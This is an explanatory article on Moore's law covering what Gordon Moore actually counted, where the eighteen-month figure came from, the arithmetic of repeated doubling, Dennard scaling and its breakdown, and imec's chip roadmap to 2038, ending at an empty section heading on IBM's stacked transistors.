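# Moore's law and the exponential growth of computing: what centuries of doubling would imply

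## What is Moore's law, and what exactly doubles?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval. Gordon Moore, a chemist, made the observation in 1965 and co-founded the chipmaker Intel three years later. He counted something much narrower than computing as a whole, and he never gave the popular figure of eighteen months as the pace. A familiar argument nevertheless assumes that computing doubles every eighteen months or so, and concludes that after a few centuries only a computer made from the matter and sunlight of the whole solar system could supply the total. This treats "computing" as one thing with one doubling time.

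A transistor is an electrically controlled switch whose voltage on one terminal determines whether current can flow between two others. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that carries many transistors and the wiring between them. Chips handle information as bits, each a 0 or a 1, typically represented by a low or a high voltage. An operation is one elementary step of a computation, and operations vary widely in size. A logical operation uses a few transistors to combine bits, for instance by outputting 1 only when both inputs are 1. An arithmetic operation adds or multiplies two numbers, and a single multiplication of 32-bit numbers takes thousands of logical operations. Processor speed is usually measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), which are arithmetic operations on numbers stored as digits plus an exponent, like 6.02 × 10²³. Physicists state the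 limits of computing in bits and logical operations, so comparing real machines with those limits requires converting between units.

### What Moore counted

Moore wrote about the price of integrated circuits in an anniversary issue of the magazine *Electronics*. In 1965 the circuits went mostly into expensive machines such as Minuteman missiles, and many engineers expected them to stay expensive. Moore recalled their reasoning at a 2005 event (Microprocessor Report, 2005). If only one transistor in five comes out working, a circuit of eight works with probability 0.2⁸, or about one time in 400,000. That calculation wrongly assumes that defects strike each transistor independently. A single flaw can take out two neighbours at once, as IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* explains, so two transistors side by side are about as likely to be hit by a defect as one alone.

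Moore (1965) based his argument in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* on the cost per component. Processing a piece of silicon costs about the same however many components it carries, so adding components lowers the cost of each. But more complex circuits are more often defective, and past a certain point the maker discards so many that the cost per component rises again. The cost per component therefore follows a U-shaped curve. In 1965 its lowest point was at about 50 components per circuit, counting resistors and diodes as well as transistors. Moore expected that point to reach about 1,000 components by 1970, at a tenth of the cost per component, and 65,000 by 1975. The yearly doubling therefore applied to the number of components per chip that minimized the cost of each component.

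According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore drew his line through only five points, covering the years 1959 to 1964, and the first was a single transistor. On a chart whose vertical axis spaces doublings evenly, the points lay close to a straight line, and he extended it by a decade. One component in 1959, doubled sixteen times, reproduces his forecast, giving 65,536 in 1975. Microprocessor Report (2004) complained that Moore's numbers are inconsistent, since 50 components doubled ten times make only 51,200, but the discrepancy disappears if the count starts from the single transistor of 1959.

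Moore saw no reason for the rate to change for at least ten years and called the longer term "a bit more uncertain". In *Gordon E. Moore*, a 1997 interview with Scientific American, he said that he had no real feeling for how precise the forecast was, and that his argument had not needed precision.

### The revision of 1975

Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, broke down the growth since 1959 into its causes. The area of the most complex chips had increased about 20-fold, and finer lines had packed components about 32 times more densely. Together these explain a 640-fold increase in components per chip, but annual doubling required about 65,000-fold. Moore attributed the remaining factor of roughly 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", much of which consisted of reducing wasted space between components. The newest memory design, the charge-coupled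 device, had hardly any wasted space left, so he expected at most another factor of four from cleverness. Further growth would then depend on larger chips and finer lines alone, and he expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade.

His own figures imply a slightly faster pace, since 640-fold growth in sixteen years is 9.3 doublings, or one every 21 months. When an audience member asked in 2005 what the pace had really been since the revision, Moore also said about 21 months. Some of that agreement is luck. Charge-coupled memories failed commercially because stray radiation corrupted their contents, so the slowdown came almost at once instead of over five years, as Mollick (2006) points out.

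Accounts differ on how well the original forecast did. Moore had predicted ten doublings in a decade and counted nine. Tuomi's 2002 critique, *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, is much harsher. The chip Moore used as his end point for 1975 stored 16,384 bits. He plotted it at roughly 32,000 components, then calculated as if it had 64,000, and Intel soon stopped making it.

Tuomi also noticed that Moore changed what he plotted, from the chips with the cheapest components in 1965 to the most complex chips anyone could make in 1975. Moore's chart has no points between 1965 and 1968 because, as he later explained, it was hard to find a product from those years that came near the limit. The curve therefore shows the limit of what could be made, not the complexity of a typical chip. In a version Moore published in 1979, most of Intel's recent chips fell below the line by a factor of ten to a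 thousand.

Popular accounts lost all of this. Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology gave Moore's law its name, and Robert Noyce, who founded Intel with Moore, reprinted the chart in two widely read articles in 1977. Mollick argues, from evidence he admits is circumstantial, that these articles established the public idea of an unbroken and universal trend. Noyce dropped Moore's restriction to "complex" circuits, so the chart appeared to cover chips in general.

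### Where the eighteen months came from

Moore told Scientific American, "I never said 18 months." The figure came from Dave House, a manager at Intel, and referred to performance. At the 2005 event, which he hosted, House explained that a two-year doubling of transistors "wasn't very useful in selling microprocessors". Performance was doubling about every 18 months, so Intel's marketing used that number, and people then repeated it as a statement about transistors. Moore, on stage with him, agreed and gave House the credit.

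The eighteen-month and two-year figures are compatible. In Moore's account, quoted in The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*, House reasoned that the number of transistors doubled every two years and that each transistor was also getting faster. A two-year doubling multiplies the count by about 1.7 in eighteen months. If performance rises in proportion to both count and speed, the transistors need to become only about 19 percent faster in that time for performance to double. A year before the event, Microprocessor Report had suggested that the eighteen-month figure came from people splitting the difference between twelve months and twenty-four. House's testimony is better evidence because Moore was there and could have contradicted it.

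Tuomi found the mistake in the semiconductor industry's official roadmap for 2001, in an IBM press release, in the work of several economists and, in April 2002, on Intel's own website, which attributed the eighteen months to Moore's 1965 article. The error becomes large over several decades. Starting from 50 components in 1965, Microprocessor Report calculated that a chip would have 37 million by 2004 if the number doubled every two years, and 3.3 billion if it doubled every eighteen months. Intel's processors that year had between 125 million and 592 million transistors, so the eighteen-month figure was too high by a factor of at least five. The actual counts correspond to a doubling every 20 to 22 months.

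### Six quantities under one name

The Chip Letter quotes Moore as saying that his law had come to mean "almost anything related to the semiconductor industry" that forms a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale. People use the name for at least six different quantities.

| Quantity | What it measures | Typical unit |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | The count on one piece of silicon | transistors |
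| Transistor density | How tightly they are packed | transistors per mm² |
| Speed of a processor | Operations that one processor performs each second | FLOP/s |
| Price-performance | The speed that one dollar buys | FLOP/s per dollar |
| Energy efficiency | Operations performed per unit of energy | operations per joule |
| Installed computing | The combined speed of all the computers in use at one time | FLOP/s |

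For decades it hardly mattered which of these quantities a writer meant, because they rose together. Smaller transistors were denser, faster and cheaper. Under Dennard scaling (the rule, valid until about 2005, that smaller transistors use proportionally less power), a denser chip ran no hotter. But nothing in the definitions of these quantities requires them to rise together.

A processor's speed and its transistor count don't always rise together. Intel's first 486 processor, in 1989, ran at 20 million instructions per second (MIPS), an instruction being a single command in a program. Improved versions reached 27 MIPS in 1990 and 41 in 1991. Mollick notes that all three had the same number of transistors. Speed doubled in two years because the engineers had improved the design. In 1998, Intel released two versions of its Celeron processor a couple of months apart, both running at 300 megahertz.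 The first had 7.5 million transistors and the second had 19 million. Tuomi explains that the added transistors were memory that Intel had moved onto the chip.

The number of components on a chip is their density multiplied by the chip's area. By Moore's figures, the count rose about 64,000-fold from 1959 to 1975, while density rose only about 3,200-fold. Larger chips accounted for the rest. Size also helps explain the count of 4 trillion transistors on a chip unveiled in 2024, which Live Science's *Science history* compares with the modest counts of the 1960s. Its maker, Cerebras, builds the chip from most of a silicon wafer, a disc that other firms cut into dozens of chips.

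Prices can change even when the technology doesn't. Moore told Scientific American in 1997 that memory chips had lost 80 percent of their price in a year. A glut caused the drop, which meant a dollar bought five times as much memory.

Installed computing differs most from the other five, and the solar-system argument depends on it. A company that fills a second warehouse with the same computers as the first has doubled its installed computing, but its chips are no denser, faster, cheaper or more efficient. It has bought twice the silicon and pays for twice the electricity. The total can therefore grow by getting more computing from the same matter or by using more matter. Moore's law is almost entirely about the first (larger chips do use more silicon), whereas a computer the size of the solar system would mainly require the second. House's eighteen months described the speed of single Intel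 processors, so the figure is no guide to how quickly the world's total grows, which also depends on how many processors people buy and how long they keep them running.

### A regularity that firms pay for

Moore's law is an observed trend, and nothing in the physics of silicon sets its doubling time at two years. Microprocessor Report likens it to Bode's law, an old rule that each planet lies about twice as far from the Sun as the one before it, which astronomers do not expect other planetary systems to obey. Over shorter periods, the doubling time has varied. Tuomi fitted trends to the transistor counts of Intel's processors and found doubling times of about 22 months for the first decade, about 33 months after the 80386 processor of the 1980s, and about 54 months within the Pentium families of the 1990s. Yet Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971 and the Pentium 4 had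 42 million in 2000, which averages out to a doubling almost exactly every two years. Much of the law's reputation for accuracy comes from comparing two endpoints in this way. Mollick regards Moore's law as a succession of different laws, each adjusted to the industry of its day.

The trend persisted, unevenly, for decades, and the people who kept it going describe it as a target. "People know they have to stay on that curve to remain competitive," Moore told Scientific American. Each new generation of manufacturing made chips both cheaper and better, so a firm that fell one generation behind was at a disadvantage on both cost and performance. The published curve also let everyone predict when the next generation was due. Moore thought this had helped Japanese memory makers most of all, because once they had seen chips go from 1 megabit to 4 to 16, they could work out the next step. Staying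 on schedule was expensive. He put Intel's research spending for 1997 at about $2.5 billion and the whole industry's at $20 to $30 billion a year.

It is less certain whether the law itself caused any of this. Tuomi denies that it drove the industry and credits unusual economic conditions, above all a market that for thirty years absorbed nearly everything the chipmakers could produce. Moore said in 2005 that if he had not plotted the curve, somebody else would have, and that he did not know whether the industry would look very different. The evidence that the law was a self-fulfilling prophecy comes largely from insiders' memories, and no one can test what would have happened without the chart. On either account, the doubling lasted because companies spent heavily to sustain it and customers bought the chips.

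Such an arrangement can lapse without any change in the laws of physics. In September 2022 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, declared Moore's law dead, and that same month Pat Gelsinger, then the head of Intel, called it "alive and well". The Chip Letter suggests that loose definitions may explain the disagreement. Intel's *Press Kit* defines the law as a doubling of transistors every two years "with minimal rise in cost". By that definition the law has already slipped, since Fortune (2024) reported that the number of transistors on a chip no longer doubles every two years.

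## What does repeated doubling add up to?

Suppose that one of these quantities kept a constant doubling time. Its present value and the doubling time would then fix its value at every later date. If N(0) is the value today, N(t) the value after t years and T the doubling time in years, then

N(t) = N(0) × 2^(t/T)

The exponent t/T is the number of doublings. With a doubling time of three years, thirty years contain ten doublings, which multiply the starting value by 2¹⁰ (1,024), or roughly a thousand. Twenty doublings multiply it by roughly a million.

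Setting t to one year converts a doubling time into annual growth. A quantity that doubles every 18 months grows 59 percent a year, because 2^(1/1.5) is about 1.59. Doubling every 24 months means growth of 41 percent a year, and doubling every 36 months means 26 percent. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports in its *Data Insights* series that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months, which multiplies it by about 2.5 each year.

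Many people instead estimate the doubling time by dividing 70 by the percentage growth per year. The physicist Albert Bartlett, in *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis* (1978), thought every American should learn this rule. It works well for interest rates. At 5 percent it gives 14 years, close to the exact answer of 14.2. But according to the website Resilience, the rule is accurate only for small percentages, and computing has grown far faster than that. At 59 percent a year, the rule gives 14 months instead of 18.

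The table shows how many times larger a quantity becomes at each pace.

| Doubling time | Annual growth | After 50 years | After 100 years | After 200 years | After 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 59% | 1.1 × 10¹⁰ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 1.4 × 10⁴⁰ | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ |
| 24 months | 41% | 3.4 × 10⁷ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1.4 × 10⁴⁵ |
| 36 months | 26% | 1.0 × 10⁵ | 1.1 × 10¹⁰ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

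The top row uses a doubling time of 18 months, which is almost exactly tenfold growth every five years. That makes twenty factors of ten in a century, so each century multiplies the total by about 10²⁰.

In an old legend, the inventor of chess asks a king for one grain of wheat on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third, and so on to the 64th. The last square is 63 doublings from the first, and the whole board needs 2⁶⁴ − 1 grains, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Bartlett estimated that this was about 500 times the world's wheat harvest of 1976. If each doubling takes eighteen months, 63 doublings take less than 95 years.

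### How long until a target?

The solar-system argument names a target and asks when growth would reach it. Solving the formula for time gives

t = T × log₂(target/start)

The base-2 logarithm (log₂) of a number is how many doublings it takes to get from 1 to that number. A factor of ten is 3.32 doublings, so a factor of 10²⁴ is about 80, which take 120 years at 18 months each and 239 years at 36 months each. Krauss and Starkman's *Universal Limits on Computation* puts the most information any civilization could ever process at 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits. Reaching that from a single bit takes 399 doublings, or about 600 years at 18 months each, which matches the paper's upper limit on how long Moore's law can continue.

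People also answer questions about time better than questions about totals. In March 2020, Schonger and Sele described an imaginary epidemic to 459 students at Swiss universities, none of them in science or engineering (*How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, 2020). The epidemic grew from 974 cases to about a million in 30 days, which is ten doublings. The students had to answer without a calculator, and the researchers varied the wording at random.

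Some students read that cases in a country grew by 26 percent a day and had to estimate the number after 30 days. Ninety percent guessed too low, and the median answer was 15,000. Among students who read that cases doubled every three days, 67 percent guessed too low, and the median answer was 256,000. Another group was told the doubling time and had to estimate how long the country would take to reach a million cases. Their median answer was 30 days, which is correct, and only 21 percent thought it would take longer.

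Knowing about the bias was not enough to prevent it. *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021), a second analysis of the same experiment, found that 83 percent of the students who saw growth rates expected most of the others to guess too low. The epidemic covered only ten doublings, and its round numbers made the timing question easy, so the result may not carry over to someone picturing two hundred doublings.

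### The starting value hardly matters

The time needed to reach a given amount of computing depends on the logarithm of the starting amount. If an estimate of the world's installed computing is wrong by a factor of a thousand, the date for reaching any target moves by about ten doublings, which is 15 years at a doubling time of 18 months or 30 years at 36 months. Such an error is tolerable over three centuries, but it would make a twenty-year forecast useless.

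Raising the target, even enormously, also adds relatively little time. In a 2011 post on the blog Do the Math, the physicist Tom Murphy assumed that the world's energy use would grow by 2.3 percent a year, or tenfold per century. He calculated that if solar panels covered all the land on Earth, raising their efficiency from 20 to 100 percent would allow only 70 more years of growth. Going from the output of one star to that of all the hundred billion in the galaxy would allow another 1,100 years. At a doubling time of eighteen months, the fivefold gain would last three and a half years and the hundred-billion-fold gain would last 55.

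### The doubling time matters greatly

The time needed to reach a target is proportional to the doubling time, so a target that is 200 years away with a doubling time of 18 months is 400 years away with one of 36 months. The totals at a fixed date differ far more. After 300 years, the slower pace gives growth by a factor of 10³⁰, and the faster one gives the square of that, 10⁶⁰. Even the popular 18 months and Moore's two years, which gave transistor counts for 2004 that differed by a factor of 90, give totals that differ by a factor of about 10¹⁵ after three centuries.

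Calculations by Richard Price, an eighteenth-century Welsh minister who wrote on annuities and public debt, show the same sensitivity. Futility Closet's *Interest of Money* (2006) reprints his calculation that a penny lent at 5 percent at the birth of Christ would by his time have grown to more than 150 million Earths of solid gold. A shilling lent at 6 percent would have exceeded a sphere of gold as wide as Saturn's orbit. A shilling was twelve pence, so the larger loan accounts for a factor of twelve, while the extra percentage point accounts for a factor of about 20 million. Price also treated 5 percent interest as "nearly the same" as doubling every fourteen years. The true doubling time of 14.2 years is 1.5 percent longer, but over almost eighteen centuries it reduces the total by a factor of 3.6.

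In his 1772 pamphlet *An Appeal to the Public, on the Subject of the National Debt*, Price wanted Britain to use compound interest to pay off its debts. He imagined a fund that spends £200,000 a year on buying back debt at 5 percent and adds all the interest it saves to the next year's purchases. In 86 years it clears £262 million. If the government takes the fund's money every other year, the fund compounds in only half of the years, which doubles its doubling time. It then clears only £28 million and loses almost nine-tenths of its effect, though Price wrote that most people would expect it to lose half.

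If a limit is distant enough, the doubling time determines whether growth reaches it within a lifetime or after several thousand years. In *This Can't Go On* (2021), the writer Holden Karnofsky calculated that a world economy growing at 2 percent a year would be 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size in 8,200 years. Every atom in the galaxy would then have to hold several economies the size of today's. He found that an economy doubling every year would reach that kind of limit within about 250 years, and one doubling every month would reach it within 20. All three cases involve between 230 and 250 doublings.

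The formula assumes a fixed doubling time, but Tuomi's figures for Intel's processors show that it can change. When it does, the total is the sum of the doublings in each period. A century of doubling every 18 months followed by two centuries of doubling every 36 months makes 133 doublings, or a factor of about 10⁴⁰. That is 10²⁰ times less than if the 18-month pace had lasted all three centuries.

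### The last few doublings

The fourth square of the chessboard holds eight grains, one more than the first three squares combined. Every later square also holds one more grain than all the squares before it. Growth by doubling can therefore use little of a resource for a long time, then use up nearly all of it in a few steps.

Bartlett illustrated this with bacteria that divide once a minute. Someone puts one bacterium into a bottle at 11:00, and the bottle is full at noon. It is half full at 11:59 and only 3 percent full at 11:55. Bartlett asked whether an average bacterium would notice a problem at 11:55. He applied the example to his home town of Boulder, Colorado, where a letter to a newspaper had argued that population growth was no concern because the valley had fifteen times as much open space as developed land. Bartlett replied that with one-sixteenth of the valley in use, Boulder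 was at 11:56, four doublings from full.

He then imagined the bacteria finding three more empty bottles at 11:59, which quadruples their space. The second bottle is full at 12:01 and all four are full at 12:02, so the discovery gives them two more minutes.

At 11:50, after fifty minutes of growth, the bacteria fill 1/1,024 of the first bottle. A process that has used a thousandth of a resource is therefore ten doublings away from using all of it. If its use doubles every eighteen months, it will use up the resource in 15 years.

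Computing can double faster than its use of energy, because efficiency improves too. Installed computing equals energy efficiency multiplied by the power that the machines draw, so the doublings of efficiency and of power add up to the doublings of computing:

1/T(computing) = 1/T(efficiency) + 1/T(power)

Suppose that installed computing doubles every 18 months and energy efficiency doubles every 36. Power use then doubles every 36 months and grows from a thousandth of the available power to all of it in 30 years. If efficiency stopped improving and computing kept its pace, power use would double every 18 months, and the same growth would take 15 years.

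Bartlett was writing about fossil fuels, which are gone once someone burns them. For such a stock, what counts is the sum of all use up to a given date. Bartlett showed that if yearly use starts at r and grows continuously at a rate k, a stock of size R lasts for

(1/k) × ln(kR/r + 1)

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. A fuel that would last 1,000 years at today's rate of use lasts 61 years if use grows by 7 percent a year, and 13 years if it doubles every eighteen months. Sunlight is different, because using it today leaves just as much for tomorrow. The simpler formula for time applies there, with the power that the computers draw as the start and the power that the Sun supplies as the target.

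Growth can stop before the bottle is full. Bartlett warned that his figures were not predictions and that real consumption would not climb steadily to the limit and then drop to zero. World oil production, for example, had grown by about 7 percent a year for roughly a century, he said in his lecture *Arithmetic, Population and Energy*. By 1973 the world had used 300 billion barrels and had 1,700 billion left, so it was almost three doublings from running out. The growth stopped anyway, because the oil-exporting countries raised their prices.

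## What kept chips improving, and why has it slowed?

Until about 2005, chips improved mainly because manufacturers kept making transistors smaller. Photolithography, which projects a circuit's pattern onto a silicon wafer with light, let them draw ever finer lines. Imec, a Belgian research institute where competing chipmakers develop future manufacturing methods together, describes the classic pace as multiplying every length by 0.7 every two years. A transistor 0.7 times as long and wide takes up 0.49 of the area, so about twice as many fit in the same space. Processing a wafer cost only a little more, so each transistor cost roughly half as much.

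Smaller transistors also switched faster and used less energy. The gate, the terminal that controls the switch, lies over a strip of silicon called the channel, with a thin insulating layer in between. The channel connects the other two terminals, the source and the drain. A smaller gate has less capacitance, so it needs less charge to reach a given voltage, and moving less charge takes less time and energy.

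### Dennard scaling

Shortening only the channel spoils the transistor, because the drain's electric field reaches into the region that the gate should control. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (1974), Robert Dennard and five colleagues at IBM avoided this by dividing every length, including the thickness of the insulator, by the same factor. They also divided the voltages by that factor, and increased the concentration of impurity atoms, which control how silicon conducts, by the same factor. The electric field (voltage divided by distance) then stays the same, and the small transistor behaves like a scaled copy of the large one.

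They tested the rule by making a transistor five times smaller, reducing the channel from 5 micrometres to 1 and the insulator from 100 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre) to 20. When they stretched the axes fivefold, the small transistor's current and voltage curves closely matched the large one's, though charge moved about 10 percent less easily through the more heavily treated silicon.

In practice the factor was about 1.4 per generation, according to the National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012). Lengths and voltages therefore shrank to about 0.7 times their previous values with each generation.

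| Quantity | Calculation | Change in one generation |
|---|---|---|
| Lengths, voltage and current | set by the rule | × 0.7 |
| Area per transistor | 0.7 × 0.7 | × 0.49 |
| Capacitance | area ÷ insulator thickness = 0.49 ÷ 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Switching delay | capacitance × voltage ÷ current = 0.7 × 0.7 ÷ 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Energy per switch | capacitance × voltage² = 0.7 × 0.49 | × 0.34 |
| Power per transistor | energy ÷ delay = 0.34 ÷ 0.7 | × 0.49 |
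| Power per area | 0.49 ÷ 0.49 | × 1 |

The same area now holds twice as many transistors, each switching 1.43 times as often, and gives off no more heat. That makes 2.9 times as many switching events per second for the same power. At two years per generation, the number doubles every 16 months, close to the 18 months that House quoted for the performance of Intel's processors.

The rule also predicts that energy per switch falls by 41 percent a year on that schedule. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) fitted a curve to measurements of real transistors and found almost the same rate for the earlier decades.

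Shrinking improved wires much less than transistors. When a wire's length falls to 0.7 and its cross-section to 0.49 of their previous values, its resistance rises by a factor of 1.43. Its capacitance falls by the same factor, so a signal takes as long to cross the wire as before, even though the transistors have become faster. Dennard and colleagues listed this as a problem in 1974, along with the higher current density in thinner wires, which makes them less reliable.

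### Why it failed around 2005

Dennard scaling works only if the voltage keeps falling, and leakage limits how far it can fall. A transistor never switches off completely. Below the threshold, the gate voltage at which the transistor turns on, the current falls exponentially at a rate that depends on temperature, not size. At room temperature, even an ideal transistor needs a drop of about 60 millivolts to reduce the current tenfold. One of the small transistors in the 1974 paper had a threshold of 0.4 volts. Multiplying that by 0.7 lowers it by 120 millivolts, which increases leakage about a hundredfold.

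Dennard and colleagues admitted that this behaviour "does not scale as desired". They considered cooling the transistors in proportion, but cold silicon conducts better, which would have disrupted the rest of the rule. Leakage hardly mattered while thresholds were high. By the early 2000s it was a large part of a chip's power use, and manufacturers could no longer lower the threshold. This meant they couldn't lower the supply voltage much either, because a transistor's speed depends on how far the supply exceeds the threshold.

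The insulator was reaching a limit at about the same time. Shape of Code explains that a significant current leaks through it once it is less than about seven atoms thick. In 2007 chipmakers began to replace it with materials such as hafnium oxide, which give the gate the same control through a thicker layer. This let transistors keep shrinking, but current still leaked through the channel, and it was still hard to lower the voltage far below one volt.

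If lengths shrink to 0.7 times their previous size and the voltage stays the same, each switch takes 0.7 times as much energy as before instead of 0.34 times. The same area then holds twice as many transistors, each switching 1.43 times as often, so it gives off about twice as much heat. After five such generations, it would give off about 35 times as much.

Voltage had also stalled in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when it stayed at 5 volts because the rest of the computer ran on 5 volts. The National Research Council notes that power density kept rising even after voltages began to fall again. By the mid-2000s chips were already hot, and their voltage could not be lowered much further. Intel cancelled Tejas, a planned version of the Pentium 4, because it used too much power. Clock speeds had stopped rising by 2007, and in Shape of Code's data the yearly fall in energy per switch slows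 from about 40 percent to 20 percent.

Chipmakers began putting several processors, or cores, on one chip. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) attributes this change to the limits on power. A core's power use is proportional to its clock speed times the square of its voltage, so lowering both speed and voltage by 20 percent cuts power use to 0.8³, or about half. Two such cores use about the same power as one fast core and do 1.6 times as much work, but the programmer has to divide the work between them. If a tenth of a program must run in sequence, no number of cores can make it more than ten times faster.

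### What has replaced plain shrinking

Chips have improved partly because the gate has gained more control over the channel. In a flat transistor, the gate covers only the top of the channel. In the FinFET, which imec says became a commercial product in 2012, the channel stands up like a fin and the gate covers three of its sides. In the nanosheet transistor, now in production, the channel is a stack of thin horizontal sheets and the gate surrounds each one. Each design leaks less current than the one before and can work at a slightly lower voltage. This line of improvement is nearly over because the gate already covers all four sides of each sheet.

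The sheets can't get much thinner either. Future transistors need silicon channels less than 10 nm thick, but imec's *The Si-based logic scaling roadmap* explains that charge moves far less easily in silicon that thin. Researchers hope to replace the silicon with crystals that form sheets a few atoms thick. *Post-silicon era gets closer as industry giants crack the 2D transistor scaling* (James, 2026) reports that imec, the chipmaker TSMC and the toolmaker ASML built such transistors on a full-size wafer, and that 94 percent of them worked. A chip with billions of transistors can tolerate very few failures, so the method is far from ready.

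Another change is moving the power wires from the front of the chip to the back. On most chips, power enters from the front and may cross fifteen or more layers of wiring to reach the transistors. Supplying it from the back shortens the path and frees space at the front for signal wires. Manufacturers can make this change only once, though they can add to the gain by moving some signal wires to the back too.

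Stacking transistors is easier to repeat. Logic circuits pair n-type and p-type transistors, which switch on at opposite voltages and now sit side by side. A complementary field-effect transistor (CFET) puts one on top of the other. Intel's experiments made logic circuits 30 to 50 percent smaller this way, according to Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026). In principle manufacturers could add more layers, since the transistors occupy less than a thousandth of the wafer's thickness. Flash memory already has hundreds of layers, but few of its cells are active at any moment. Heat is a bigger problem for logic because its transistors switch constantly and every added layer has to shed its heat through the same surface.

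Building even two layers of transistors is difficult. One method etches both transistors in a single sequence of steps through a tall, narrow structure. The other makes them separately but flips the wafer twice, which distorts it and makes the connections hard to align. Imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies* reports that a new way of contacting the lower transistor from the back of the wafer raised the share of lower transistors that survived manufacture from 45 to 85 percent.

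Manufacturers also join several dies (pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) in one package. Small dies lose less silicon to defects than one large die, and each can use the manufacturing process that suits it. Putting memory next to the processor also saves energy. Fetching a number from memory outside the chip takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers takes about 3.7. Makers can keep adding dies for as long as they can power and cool the package, but twice the dies means twice the silicon, so to that extent the extra computing comes from using more matter rather than using it better.

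Specialised chips save energy by doing less work other than arithmetic. In a general-purpose processor, the circuits that interpret and schedule an instruction use 20 to 40 picojoules, several times the energy of the multiplication it triggers. An AI chip performs thousands of multiplications per instruction, so the overhead per multiplication is almost zero. Removing the overhead entirely would cut the combined energy of overhead and multiplication by a factor of 6 to 12, but this saving can be made only once.

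Arithmetic takes less energy at lower precision. A 16-bit multiplication uses about 1.1 picojoules, less than a third of what a 32-bit one uses. A processor's rated speed can therefore jump when its maker switches to shorter numbers, even if the transistors are no better. Neural networks work well despite the extra rounding, but many scientific calculations do not. Designers can also halve the length of a 32-bit number only five times before reaching a single bit.

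### What "2 nm" measures

Chipmakers call each manufacturing generation a node and label it with a length, such as 2 nm. The label once referred to a real dimension, such as the length of the gate or half the spacing between wires, but it no longer does. Manufacturers kept multiplying the number by about 0.7 for each new node even after dimensions stopped shrinking that fast, which gives the series 7, 5, 3, 2, 1.4, 1 and 0.7.

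The actual spacings are much larger. At the 2 nm node, neighbouring gates are 48 nm apart from centre to centre and the closest wires are 22 nm apart, according to Always Be Curious. At the 7 nm node, the wires were 40 nm apart, according to Bits&Chips' *Imec's new roadmap extends to the angstrom age*. Even people who use the node names confuse them with measurements. IBM Research's *Introducing the first sub-1 nanometer node chip* describes "transistor nodes" that are 0.7 nm wide, which would be about three atoms, but later explains that the figure refers to a generation of chips, not the width of the wires.

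### A common timetable

A chipmaker can use finer patterns only when its suppliers have the right lenses, light sources, chemicals and measuring instruments ready at the same time. From the 1990s the industry coordinated this work through a shared roadmap, which became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. It set target dimensions for each future year and marked in red the targets that nobody yet knew how to meet. Suppliers planned their research around those dates, which helped make the trend self-fulfilling.

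The roadmap could direct money and effort at an obstacle, but it couldn't guarantee that a solution existed. Its last edition, from 2015, predicted that further shrinking would stop being economical by 2021 and that density would then grow by stacking transistors (*Transistors may stop shrinking in five years*, Physics Today, 2016). Shrinking has instead continued slowly, and no one yet mass-produces stacked logic transistors.

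Imec now publishes the best-known roadmap. Its chief executive, Patrick Vandenameele, presented the latest version in May 2026, and the trade press published the details in June. Generations after 2 nm are named in ångströms (tenths of a nanometre), so A14 is 1.4 nm. The figures below come from Always Be Curious and from TrendForce's *imec Roadmap Extends to A3 by 2038* (2026). They describe the standard cell, a small block of logic from which designers assemble circuits. Its width depends on the spacing between gates, so the last column multiplies that spacing by the cell's height.

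| Node | Expected year | Gate spacing | Cell height | Cell area compared with N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 (2 nm) | 2026 | 48 nm | 132 nm | 1.00 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 0.82 |
| A5 | 2035–2036 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 0.42 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 0.31 |

On these figures, logic density rises 3.2-fold in twelve years, a doubling every seven years. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would give a 64-fold rise. If the node names were real dimensions, going from 2 nm to 0.3 nm would shrink areas 44-fold. Most of the planned gain comes from shorter cells, which depend on stacking the two types of transistor. Gate spacing contributes only a factor of 1.2 and stays at about 42 nm from A10, around 2030, until A5. Imec also plans to stack whole layers of circuits, which would put more transistors under each square millimetre than the table shows. This would use more silicon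 and produce more heat.

The light used to print chips also leaves limited room for improvement. The finest detail a machine can print in one exposure is proportional to the wavelength divided by the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics collect. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Raising the aperture from 0.33 to 0.55 improved the resolution from 13 nm to 8 nm. Imec expects to need an aperture of 0.75 by the A3 generation. An aperture of 1, the limit in a vacuum, would give a resolution of about 4.5 nm. Repeated exposures can print finer patterns, but they take longer and cost more.

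Imec's dates have also slipped. Tom's Hardware's *Imec Reveals Sub-1nm Transistor Roadmap, 3D-Stacked CMOS 2.0 Plans* described an earlier roadmap that had the CFET arriving in 2028. The 2026 version moved it to the A7 node, around 2033. In November 2026 Vandenameele put commercial use at 2036, according to the Chinese news report *跟韬定律一个方向！芯片上下堆叠，商用要等到2036年* (凤凰网, 2026). The A2 node has moved from 2036 to about 2041. The industry could therefore miss even the target of doubling every seven years.

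### IBM's stacked transistors

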